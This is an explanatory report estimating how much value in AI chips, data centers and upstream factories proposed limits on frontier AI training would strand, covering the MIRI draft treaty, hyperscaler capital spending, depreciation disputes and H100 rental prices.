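# How much value limits on frontier AI would strand, and how much of it would be compensated

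## What it means for a limit on AI to strand value

A limit on frontier AI is a law or treaty that stops companies from developing the most capable general-purpose models beyond some point. Companies build these models through training, in which software adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model performs well. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Both training and inference need accelerators, which are chips for AI computation such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Data centers house thousands of accelerators and have their own power contracts, leases and loans. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data center companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, own many of the accelerators. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave borrow money to buy accelerators and rent them out. All these owners invested expecting both training and inference to stay lawful.

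If governments forbid part of that work, the equipment loses value, and so do the contracts behind it and the companies that hold them. Economists call an asset stranded when a change in law, technology or demand destroys its value before its owner planned to retire it. The term is often used for coal plants and oil reserves under climate policy. Owners of AI assets will cite the size of their losses when they oppose a limit, and courts may have to decide whether anyone owes them money for those losses. A government that badly wants the limit may pay them whether or not a court would order it to.

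### One cluster, four values

The stranded value of an asset is what it would have been worth without the limit, minus what it is worth with the limit in the best use still open to its owner:

> stranded value = value without the limit − the larger of (value in permitted use, salvage value)

Value in permitted use is what the owner can still earn by running the asset lawfully. Salvage value is what someone else would pay for it, whether a buyer with another lawful use or a scrap dealer. The owner can run the asset or sell it, but not both, so the formula subtracts only the larger value.

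Suppose a neocloud bought a cluster of 1,000 accelerators two years ago for $40 million (all numbers here are invented). The part of that money it could not recover by selling the cluster is a sunk cost. That cost matters to its lenders and perhaps to a judge, but it does not affect what the cluster can earn from now on.

The neocloud's accountants spread the purchase over five years, at $8 million a year, so the cluster now has a book value of $24 million. That figure depends on an accounting convention, and if they had chosen six years, they would report about $26.7 million for the same machines.

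Replacement cost is the price of buying the same computing capacity new today. It might be $20 million, because newer accelerators do more per dollar. Market value is what a buyer would pay for the two-year-old cluster itself, which has less life left and draws more power for each calculation. That might be $15 million. On these figures, the cluster's market value had already fallen $25 million below its purchase price before anyone proposed a limit.

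If a government bans large training runs but allows inference, the neocloud can rent the cluster out for inference at lower rates. That business is worth $11 million, more than the $3 million a reseller would pay, so the stranded value is $15 million minus $11 million, or $4 million. If the government instead orders the cluster shut down and the neocloud can sell only the racks and cabling, for $1 million, the stranded value is $14 million. A newspaper could report "$40 million of chips stranded" in either case, but after the training ban that figure would be ten times too high.

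The value without the limit is hard to estimate because nobody can observe it once the limit is in force. It depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened to the asset if no government had acted. If a slump in the AI market would have cut the cluster's value to $9 million anyway, and its value for inference to $7 million, the limit strands $2 million and the slump accounts for the rest of the loss. Share prices give only a rough estimate of a limit's effect, since a one-day market fall like that of 14 September 2026 reflects other news as well as fear of a limit. The formula can also give a negative result, because a rule that stops new accelerators from arriving makes the old ones scarce and may leave their owners richer than before.

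### The loss, the entitlement and the price of consent

The neocloud would lose $4 million under the training ban. It may be legally entitled to compensation for all of that loss, part of it or none. Courts do not make the state compensate owners for every fall in value. In US law, the owner would usually have to show a regulatory taking, which is a rule that burdens property so heavily that the government must pay as if it had taken the property.

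The price of consent is the least that would persuade the owner to stop fighting the limit. It can exceed the owner's loss, because a company with good lawyers and allies in the legislature can demand extra for giving up its power to delay the limit, and one that expects its cluster to earn more than its market value implies will want payment for those earnings. The price can also be lower than the loss. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company gave that cost as a reason for common standards. A developer in that position loses less from a rule that also binds its rivals than from stopping alone, and might accept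 the rule without payment. The same is doubtful for chipmakers and neoclouds, because they sell to all the competitors and would lose sales if a rule slowed the race.

A limit's cost to society also differs from owners' losses. Suppose half of the cluster's hours already went to customers who ran inference. When the trainers leave and rents fall evenly, those customers pay $2 million less for the same service over the remaining life of the machines. Half of the neocloud's loss is therefore a transfer to them. Compensation is also a transfer, from taxpayers to owners, apart from the cost of raising the tax and running the scheme. But owners' losses leave out a real cost to users, some of whom would have valued a better model well above its price.

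The owners' accounts do not include the harm that a limit prevents, although preventing it is the reason for the limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, hold that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. A reader who agrees, and who thinks the chance is that high, will find almost any figure for stranded value small, while one who thinks the danger is imaginary will see the same figure as waste. An estimate of stranded value cannot settle that disagreement, but both readers need it to know who will resist a limit and how hard.

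### Three kinds of limit

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, AI that would surpass people at all cognitive tasks. Their paper contains a full draft treaty, which a coalition led by the United States and China would run. The treaty's measures would cost owners very different amounts, and separating three kinds of limit makes them easier to price.

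A *size cap* bans training runs above a set amount of computation and leaves all other AI work and chip sales unrestricted. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Article IV of the MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. The paper calls these numbers best guesses. They are low, since by its count developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. It also calculates that a site with computing power equivalent to 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia accelerator, would reach the ceiling in 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. A cap at this level would end frontier training at such a site,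 and the site's remaining value would depend almost entirely on demand for inference.

The cap would probably change over time. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed cap would allow increasingly capable systems. For the same reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel revise the cap regularly. An owner valuing a cluster under a cap therefore has to guess at later caps too. The paper's scheme, a "Compute Pause Button", would enforce the cap partly in the hardware, through tamper-proof limits on computation and licenses that a chip needs in order to run. It would also add export controls and production quotas, and the quotas would make it more than a pure size cap.

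A *freeze* stops frontier training and the addition of new AI chips but lets existing chips do permitted work under monitoring. Articles V to VII of the MIRI draft contain much of what a freeze would need. Each government would have 120 days to bring every cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 of chips in 2025) into declared sites open to inspection. Owners would keep title to their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are and keep running old models, while the owner of a small cluster might have to send the chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

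The draft treaty would let factories keep producing new chips under monitoring, though the coalition's council could cap yearly output at a level that allows for replacement and "modest expansion". It includes a ban on all production only as a fallback in case monitoring fails. According to the notes to a parallel version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the world would then lose whatever the chips that were never made could have produced in permitted work.

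A *shutdown* switches off or dismantles large AI clusters. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips but decided that the extra safety was not clearly worth the cost. Yet Article VII requires owners to power off any hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify, so a freeze could turn into a shutdown site by site. They would let inference continue partly because they judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They warn that monitoring gets harder the longer capabilities grow. By 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was proposing a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If running a finished model is itself hazardous, the value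 of permitted use shrinks along with the value of training.

The MIRI draft would also reduce salvage value. Owners would have to give the treaty body 14 days' notice and get its approval before transferring any AI chips. The body would presume approval for sales inside the coalition and denial for sales outside it, but a buyer inside the coalition would face the same restrictions on use as the seller. Nobody could resell parts of a decommissioned chip without express authorization. A cluster that is not allowed to run would therefore have a salvage value close to zero unless a government bought the hardware.

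A limit's duration matters as much as its strictness. Scher and colleagues expect a halt to last perhaps decades and put the life cycle of an AI chip at a few years, so owners could not wait out the treaty with the chips they have now. A 90-day rule would mostly cause delay.

### What the drafts offer owners

No article of the MIRI draft obliges a government to pay anyone for lost value, but the commentary raises payment in two places. One is a note to Article V, which suggests that the United States might centralize chips under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government seize private property for public purposes if it pays "appropriate compensation". Owners would then be entitled to payment, though the clause fits seized chips much better than chips that stay in private hands with new limits on their use.

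The other passage, in an appendix on how to find hidden hardware, proposes "storage and compensation programs", in which governments buy chips outright or offer inducements such as subsidized electricity, and buy broken chips at a reduced price to certify their destruction. These payments belong under the price of consent. A table of methods for domestic authorities rates such programs very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful at 1,000. It gives no rating at 10,000 and above, presumably because governments can find sites of that size without paying for help. Since the vast majority of AI chips sit in relatively few facilities, such a program would leave most of the stranded value uncompensated. Neither passage names a sum or mentions lost profits.

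Al Ramiah and colleagues tabulate their mechanisms, from hardware caps to production controls, and no payment to owners is among them.

### Where policy stood at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding limit on training exists, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI 'catastrophe for humanity'* describes the restrictions coming from the companies as voluntary.

The strictest proposal before the US Congress is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September and that Sanders intends to revive in January. According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place, and would ban superintelligence permanently. The summary lists penalties, including a "corporate death penalty" and up to 20 years in prison,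 but no compensation. Its definition of superintelligence covers any system that matches human capabilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, and the ban extends to deployment. On a broad reading, some models already in service might fall under the ban, and their owners would then lose inference revenue as well as the right to train. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

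Executives have asked for slower and looser limits. On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The proposal would work much like a size cap, but with a different measure. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it a "high-level idea", and it has no numbers yet. Amodei's outline of the same day would let the government block models it judges unsafe. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", Common Dreams reports, though Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

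The United States and China are holding talks on AI, but so far these have not covered training. In September they set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the official wording quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced accelerators, including those that Chinese firms rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These controls are binding and reduce chipmakers'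 sales, but they restrict who may buy or rent accelerators and do not cap the size of a training run.

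## Counting and valuing the chips and data centers already built

At the end of 2026, the world's AI chips and the buildings and power equipment that serve them have a book value of very roughly $1 trillion to $1.2 trillion if their owners write the chips off over six years, or $0.8 trillion to $1 trillion if they do so over three. Nobody publishes this total, so outsiders have to estimate it from company spending or chip sales. The spending figures come from audited accounts, but they also include ordinary cloud servers and delivery trucks. The chip counts cover only AI, but they rely on estimated prices and leave out the buildings. Both methods estimate the value of the equipment a limit could affect, but how much of that value it would strand depends on what the equipment could still earn.

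### What four companies have spent

The usual way to value a stock of equipment is to add up past investment and subtract the part that has worn away:

> stock = sum over years of investment × (1 − age ÷ useful life)

The result is the equipment's book value under straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year.

According to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had over $210 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and their full-year forecasts total $720 billion to $740 billion. For earlier years, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives $416 billion in 2025 and $251 billion in 2024, and the July 2026 edition of *Follow the CAPEX* gives $155 billion in 2023. The annual totals include finance leases, which are in effect purchases on credit. Counts that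 omit them miss $29 billion of Microsoft's 2025 capital spending, about a quarter of the total.

Servers wear out much faster than buildings and grid connections, so they need to be treated separately. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally writes off over six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which have lives of seven to 40 years. This estimate assumes the same split for all four companies. A 15-year life is reasonable for the long-lived part, and *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses it for buildings, power and cooling in its financial model of a data center.

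If each year's purchases all happened on 1 July, the four companies' stock on 31 December 2026 comes out as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Spending | Servers and networking (65%) | Left after 6-year write-off | Buildings and power (35%) | Left after 15-year write-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 155 | 101 | 42 | 54 | 42 |
| 2024 | 251 | 163 | 95 | 88 | 73 |
| 2025 | 416 | 270 | 203 | 146 | 131 |
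| 2026 | 730 | 475 | 435 | 256 | 247 |
| Total | 1,552 | 1,009 | 775 | 543 | 493 |

The total is about $1.27 trillion. The split matters little, since raising the server share to 60%, the figure Mint's *Big Tech’s spending spree is about far more than capex* reports for Alphabet early in the year, adds only $10 billion. The estimate is probably a little low because depreciation starts only when equipment enters service, so unfinished sites are still in the accounts at full cost. It also leaves out everything the four companies bought before 2023, which cost nearly $800 billion over two decades but had much less to do with AI.

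Almost half of the four years' spending came in 2026. Fitzgerald thinks spending is likely to reach $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry slows down seriously. That would raise the stock to about $2 trillion by the end of 2027, so a limit adopted a year later would apply to over 50% more equipment.

### How much of the spending is for AI

Amazon's warehouses and trucks are the easiest part to exclude. In 2025 its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $96.5 billion of the company's $134.7 billion in spending, and the remaining $38 billion was 9% of the four-company total. In the third quarter of 2026 AWS spent $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion, and the rest was 13% of the four-company total. Subtracting a tenth from each year's spending lowers the stock to about $1.14 trillion.

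What remains includes a lot of ordinary computing. AWS rents out storage and conventional servers, and Alphabet runs Search and YouTube on the same infrastructure as its AI models. Alphabet says the vast majority of its technical spending supports AI. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, says most of the company's $220 billion in spending for 2026 will go to AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. Neither statement gives a percentage. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power and investment in AI, reviewed the filings of the four companies and Oracle and notes that the exact share spent on AI is not available.

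Reaching a precise figure would still require deciding which uses of the chips to count. Google and Meta use accelerators to rank search results, videos and advertisements, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes these systems as likely very lucrative. They are AI by any technical definition, but a limit on frontier training would barely affect them.

### What a one-gigawatt site costs

To get from chips to whole data centers, one needs to know what surrounds a chip and what it costs. The industry measures sites by electrical power, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear power plant. In the cost model behind its data center hub, Epoch AI puts a typical site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power:

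| Part of the site | Cost per gigawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, chips and other IT hardware | $30 billion | 68% |
| Land, building shell, power and cooling equipment, construction labor | $14 billion | 32% |

Bernstein, an investment research firm, also puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of the budget. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, its breakdown, assigns about 6% to generators and turbines, 5% to transformers, 4% to backup power supplies and 4% to cooling. Network switches account for 3%, and storage for at most 1.5%. Bank of America, cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, gives IT equipment a larger share, about 80%, and expects 84% for sites with Nvidia's new Rubin chips. The split affects how much value a limit would strand, because the building can outlast several generations of chips and its owner may find a tenant with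 no interest in AI. Bank of America's estimates imply that less of the money is in the building and more is in equipment that is at greater risk of being stranded.

Actual projects can cost more. Nebius, an AI cloud company, expects to need about $250 billion for 5 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs*. Construction is cheaper in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data center costs $2.4 billion to build there, compared with $4 billion in the United States.

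### Counting the chips

Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else and discloses more about them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. It had also shipped 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October of that year. Both counts exclude China. Epoch AI uses press reports and analysts' estimates to derive a price of $33,000 to $42,000 for the first main Blackwell version and $38,000 to $49,000 for its successor. At an average of $40,000, the Blackwell chips cost $120 billion, bringing the total for both generations to $220 billion. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing between February 2023 and October 2025 was $252 billion. Chips for China and older models plausibly explain much of the difference, so the counts and prices are reasonably consistent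 with the revenue.

Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. If revenue grew at a steady 20% a quarter over that year, the company sold about $333 billion of data center equipment in those twelve months. About 80% to 85% of its data center revenue normally comes from computing and the rest from networking. At the price of the later Blackwells, the computing revenue would represent roughly 6 million more chips. Nvidia would then have delivered about 13 million Hoppers and Blackwells in total, for which buyers paid some $490 billion.

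Nvidia's total data center revenue since February 2022, including networking gear and chips sold to China, is $642 billion. With a six-year write-off, about $500 billion of that was left at the end of October 2026.

A full estimate also has to include the data center sites. In Epoch AI's cost model, land, buildings and power cost $14 billion for every $30 billion of IT hardware. At that ratio, and with a 15-year life, the sites add $274 billion, for a total of about $780 billion. This total is somewhat low because other companies assemble most of the servers that contain Nvidia's chips. In one parts list that Epoch AI cites, a complete server with eight H100s costs 38% more than the chips alone, and much of the difference does not appear in Nvidia's accounts.

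Nvidia's revenue also leaves out chips designed by other companies, such as Google and Amazon. Epoch AI finds that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to its own TPUs. Epoch AI measures each chip's speed as a multiple of an H100's, and estimates that all makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Nvidia sold perhaps 13 million of these, assuming a Blackwell is 2.3 times as fast as an H100, which is the ratio Epoch AI gives for Google's latest TPU. That leaves about a third of the world's capacity to other makers.

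The addition is smaller in dollars. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database values TPUs at what Google pays its supplier, Broadcom, whereas buyers of Nvidia's chips also pay Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%. If the other makers' equipment costs 50% to 100% as much as Nvidia's for the same capacity, including it raises the total by a quarter to a half. The world's stock of AI equipment and sites is then worth between $970 billion and $1.17 trillion.

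These figures are for chips delivered, some of which are not yet running. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold, which implies that only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Deliveries up to October 2026 are therefore a fair guide to how many chips are running around the new year.

### Where the two estimates differ

The spending method gives $1.14 trillion for four companies, and the chip method gives about the same for the whole world, so the two totals cannot cover the same equipment. Epoch AI estimates that these four and Oracle hold 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, so the four alone may hold about two-thirds. Their share of the chip-based total would then be $650 billion to $780 billion, or 57% to 68% of the book value that their spending implies.

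The remainder, a third or more, would be ordinary servers, storage, land, half-built sites and server parts that Nvidia does not sell. That is a larger non-AI share than Alphabet's "vast majority" suggests, although the estimate depends heavily on the assumed cost of TPUs and on buildings that went up before their chips arrived. The chip-based total is the better starting point for assessing a limit on AI, while the spending total is a useful ceiling on what these four owners could claim to have at risk.

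Spending by the four also leaves out a good many owners:

- Oracle and the neoclouds buy on their own account. Some neoclouds are much bigger on paper than on the ground: Nscale had 25,000 advanced chips running in August 2026 and plans for nearly 500,000, according to Hindustan Times.
- Outside investors fund some sites that hyperscalers will use. Meta puts up only 20% of the $41 billion that its projects in Louisiana and Texas will cost, and will lease the buildings.
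- Chinese companies own Huawei's chips and the weakened Nvidia models that US export rules allowed. Epoch AI's ownership figures include both but leave out smuggled chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic add little to the total because they rent nearly all the computing power they use. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States had about 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing capacity in 2025, and the European Union less than 5%. A limit adopted only by the United States would cover about three-quarters of that capacity, if the US share has held since then.

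### How long an accelerator lasts

All these totals depend on how long the chips are assumed to last. Investors have argued about this since November 2025, when Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, accused the hyperscalers of overstating their profits. He argued that they were writing off Nvidia's chips over five or six years, although Nvidia brings out a new product every two to three. According to Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge*, he estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 and called the practice one of the most common frauds of the time.

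The companies have changed their estimates of server life in different directions, though their machines are much the same. Meta lengthened the estimated life of its servers to five and a half years from January 2025. Longer lives for servers and network equipment added $2.6 billion to its earnings that year, which totaled $60.5 billion, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*. Amazon went from six years back to five and recorded $889 million of extra expense in the first nine months of 2025.

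Burry treats the time between product launches as a chip's useful life. Sales of the H100 and its close relative, the H200, are evidence against that. Nvidia began shipping H100s in late 2022, and sales of the older chips rose again in mid-2025, when Blackwell already made up some 70% of Nvidia's AI computing revenue. Epoch AI estimates their average price at about $25,600 in 2025, down from $28,200 in 2024. Few buyers would pay that for a chip with a year of useful life left. Scarcity may explain part of this, since buyers who could not get Blackwells had to buy what was available. No H100 is five years old yet, so a six-year life is still a forecast.

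Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, objects more to the accounting rules than to the useful lives the companies assume for their equipment, which he does not find unreasonable. US standards do not require a company to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, and a company that changes its estimate of an asset's useful life adjusts only future charges. For both reasons, reported depreciation is a poor guide to how much value the equipment has lost so far. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a four-year life for IT equipment in their model, and Epoch AI considers a lifespan of three to six years likely.

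The effect on the totals is smaller than the dispute might suggest (in billions of dollars, with buildings always at 15 years):

| Stock | Chips last 3 years | 5 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hyperscalers, all spending since 2023 | 1,050 | 1,220 | 1,270 |
| The same, less a tenth for Amazon's other businesses | 950 | 1,100 | 1,140 |
| Nvidia's data center equipment, worldwide | 380 | 480 | 500 |
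| The same, with land, buildings and power | 650 | 750 | 780 |
| All makers' equipment, with land, buildings and power | 810–980 | 940–1,130 | 970–1,170 |

Halving the assumed life of the chips lowers the total by only about a sixth, because so much of the equipment is less than a year old and has hardly depreciated on any schedule. The gap would widen quickly under a freeze, because buying would stop. The four companies' servers and networking gear have a book value of $775 billion with a six-year life and $558 billion with a three-year one. Two years after all purchases stopped, the same machines would have a book value of about $440 billion with the six-year life and $80 billion with the three-year one. The owners chose the depreciation schedule, and a government that paid them book value two years into a freeze would pay more than five times as much on the six-year schedule as on the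 three-year one.

The yearly cost of running a data center depends on the chips' life even more than book value does. In a second model, Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site filled with Blackwell chips at $8.5 billion, including a return on the capital. That cost would be about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasted three years and about $7 billion if it lasted seven. If Burry is right, many clusters earn less than their owners believe, and some of the loss those owners would blame on a limit would have happened anyway.

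### When the books exceed the cost of replacement

Even a correct useful life does not make book value a good measure of what a chip is worth. Straight-line depreciation accounts for the years that have passed. It ignores any fall in the price of new computing power. If that price drops by a fraction *g* each year, a new chip with the capacity of one bought *t* years ago for price *P* costs *P* × (1 − *g*)^*t*. After a deduction for the years already used up, the two measures are:

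> book value = P × (1 − t ÷ life)
>
> replacement cost of the remaining life = P × (1 − g)^t × (1 − t ÷ life)

Book value is the higher of the two whenever prices have fallen.

An H100 bought in mid-2024 for $28,200 and depreciated over six years has a book value of $16,450 at the end of 2026. If a Blackwell costs $37,200 and does 2.3 times as much work, an H100's capacity costs about $16,200 to buy new, which implies a price decline of 20% a year. The H100 has only three and a half of its six years left, so its replacement cost is about $9,400, some $7,000 below its book value. Depreciating it over three years would instead understate its replacement cost, with a book value of $4,700.

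Owners do not have to adjust the book value of their equipment to match its market price. US accounting rules require a write-down of working equipment only when the cash it should still bring in falls short of its book value, so an H100 that rents well can go years without one. Book value therefore measures how much of their spending owners have yet to recover. That matters for a claim based on reliance loss, which is money already spent in the expectation that an activity would stay lawful. Replacement cost is closer to what a buyer would pay.

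New computing power does not always get cheaper, though. The April 2026 edition of Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that soaring component costs had become the main complaint on hyperscalers' investor calls, and that a dollar of spending bought less new capacity than before. If that lasts, the replacement cost of older chips will rise toward their book value and may pass it. But Epoch AI estimates that a first-generation Blackwell costs about $6,400 to make, less than a fifth of its selling price, so Nvidia has a lot of room to cut prices if demand weakens. A price cut would lower the value of every chip already in service, with or without a limit on frontier AI.

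### The factories upstream

The boom has also filled the factories that make accelerator parts. Foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC make the processors, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make the memory. Packaging lines then mount the two side by side. These plants belong to other companies and are additional to the stock of chips and data centers.

The value of the upstream factories is harder to estimate, because a factory seldom works for AI alone. Bernstein calculates that foundries, memory makers and the makers of chip factory equipment each receive about $1 billion to $1.2 billion for every gigawatt of data center. The equipment makers' share approximates what chipmakers spend on tools to serve one gigawatt. At $30 billion of IT hardware per gigawatt, Nvidia's sales since 2022 would fill about 21 gigawatts, and including other makers' chips raises the total to between 27 and 32. That implies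 $27 billion to $39 billion of factory tools, before depreciation. This estimate excludes factory buildings and older production lines converted to AI. Even at twice that amount, the upstream factories would be worth little compared with a trillion dollars of chips and data centers.

Chip factories are more exposed than data centers because they depend on new orders, while a data center earns money from chips it already has. A freeze could leave every existing cluster running and still take away most of the factories' AI business at once, whereas a size cap would leave them free to sell. Some production lines could switch back to other products. TSMC's can make processors for phones and laptops, and memory makers can return to ordinary memory, but packaging lines built for accelerators have few other customers. The factories that do switch would also sell at lower prices. Samsung's margin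 reached a record 72% in early 2026 because AI companies wanted more memory than anyone could make, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*. A freeze would end that shortage.

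## What the hardware would be worth with and without a limit

An H100 bought in mid-2024 has a book value of about $16,450 at the end of 2026 if its owner writes it off over six years. One-year rental contracts for H100s stood at $2.35 per chip-hour in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by IntuitionLabs. At that rate, a chip rented around the clock brings in $20,600 a year, and if power, space and staff take a fifth of that, the owner keeps about $16,500, roughly the chip's entire book value. The rent also has to pay for the server around the chip, but an order to switch the chip off would still cost its owner far more than its book value. A limit that let the owner keep renting it out at $2.35 would cost nothing. The loss depends on what the hardware would earn with and without the limit, and the purchase price is a poor guide to either.

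### How much computing a limit would free

A limit that stops frontier training frees the chips used for it and adds them to the supply available for whatever work remains lawful. The best recent evidence on how many chips that would be comes from Anthropic, which disclosed its computing costs before selling shares to the public in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers and up to another 7% to serving free users. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, which is partly inference and might remain lawful to that extent. Research and training took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

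These companies are only part of the market. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI) total 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, or 38% of the roughly 16 million then running worldwide. If these developers used half to two-thirds of that for training and research, that work took 19% to 25% of the world's AI computing. The share has probably grown. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to expand faster than the rest of the industry this year. Smaller developers train models too. According to CIO Dive, the technology research firm Gartner once forecast that inference would account for 55% of spending on rented AI computing in 2026. That would leave 45% for training, but much of it would be in runs too small for a size cap to affect.

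Large training runs use a small share of AI computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of training two Chinese developers' released models with the research spending in their stock market filings. Final runs came to 23% of research computing at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was about 10%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. If the five big developers are similar, their final runs occupy 2% to 6% of the world's AI computing.

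A size cap could therefore free 5% or 25% of the world's chips, depending on how much research developers still do. Most experiments are smaller than the run they prepare for, and many would stay under the cap. A developer that can never do the big run has less reason to pay for them, but it might instead do more, because better methods would be the only lawful way left to improve a model. A freeze would probably free closer to 25%, since inspectors would have to approve what each large cluster does.

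### Moving a cluster from training to inference

Anthropic already moves chips between the two kinds of work. Its filing describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", spread over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Whole clusters have also moved quickly from one user to another. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis for its own models and then agreed to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Epoch AI put the price at up to $15 billion a year, including part of a second site. The deal is good evidence that a cluster can be rented to a new tenant, but weaker evidence that it can be switched from training to other work, because Anthropic may be training on it.

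Hardware moved from training to inference would lose some of its value. Users want quick answers, so inference needs chips that are close to them and available at once. Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), which publishes rental prices for computing in China, reports in *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* that inference customers pay extra for machines they can have immediately. SMM's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* adds that rents are highest around the big cities. A remote training campus with cheap power would probably earn less.

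Older chips also lag further behind in inference than in raw arithmetic. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because the newest chips are especially good at that work. A two-year-old training cluster would therefore provide a smaller share of the world's inference capacity than of its total computing capacity.

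### What older accelerators rent and sell for

In 2025 most observers expected old chips to lose their value fast. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that H100 rents fell from a peak of about $8 an hour in late 2024 to between $2.85 and $3.50 by December 2025. More than 300 providers had entered the market. According to SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage*, analysts criticized any cloud company that depreciated its chips over six years.

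Rents on one-year H100 contracts then rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, and customers booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. The Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) uses a Silicon Data index that rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August. On 1 October the neocloud Nebius raised its list price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

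The size of the increase is uncertain. Two articles from late October report different figures from the same data, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took from the data provider Ornn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents are up 35% since January and those of its successor, the H200, are up 160%. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) puts the increases at 54% and 143%. According to the first article, rents were 9% to 143% higher than six-year depreciation would imply. The second gives 9% and 143% as the lowest and highest rises since January, so it may have confused the two measures. In both articles, even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did at the start of the year.

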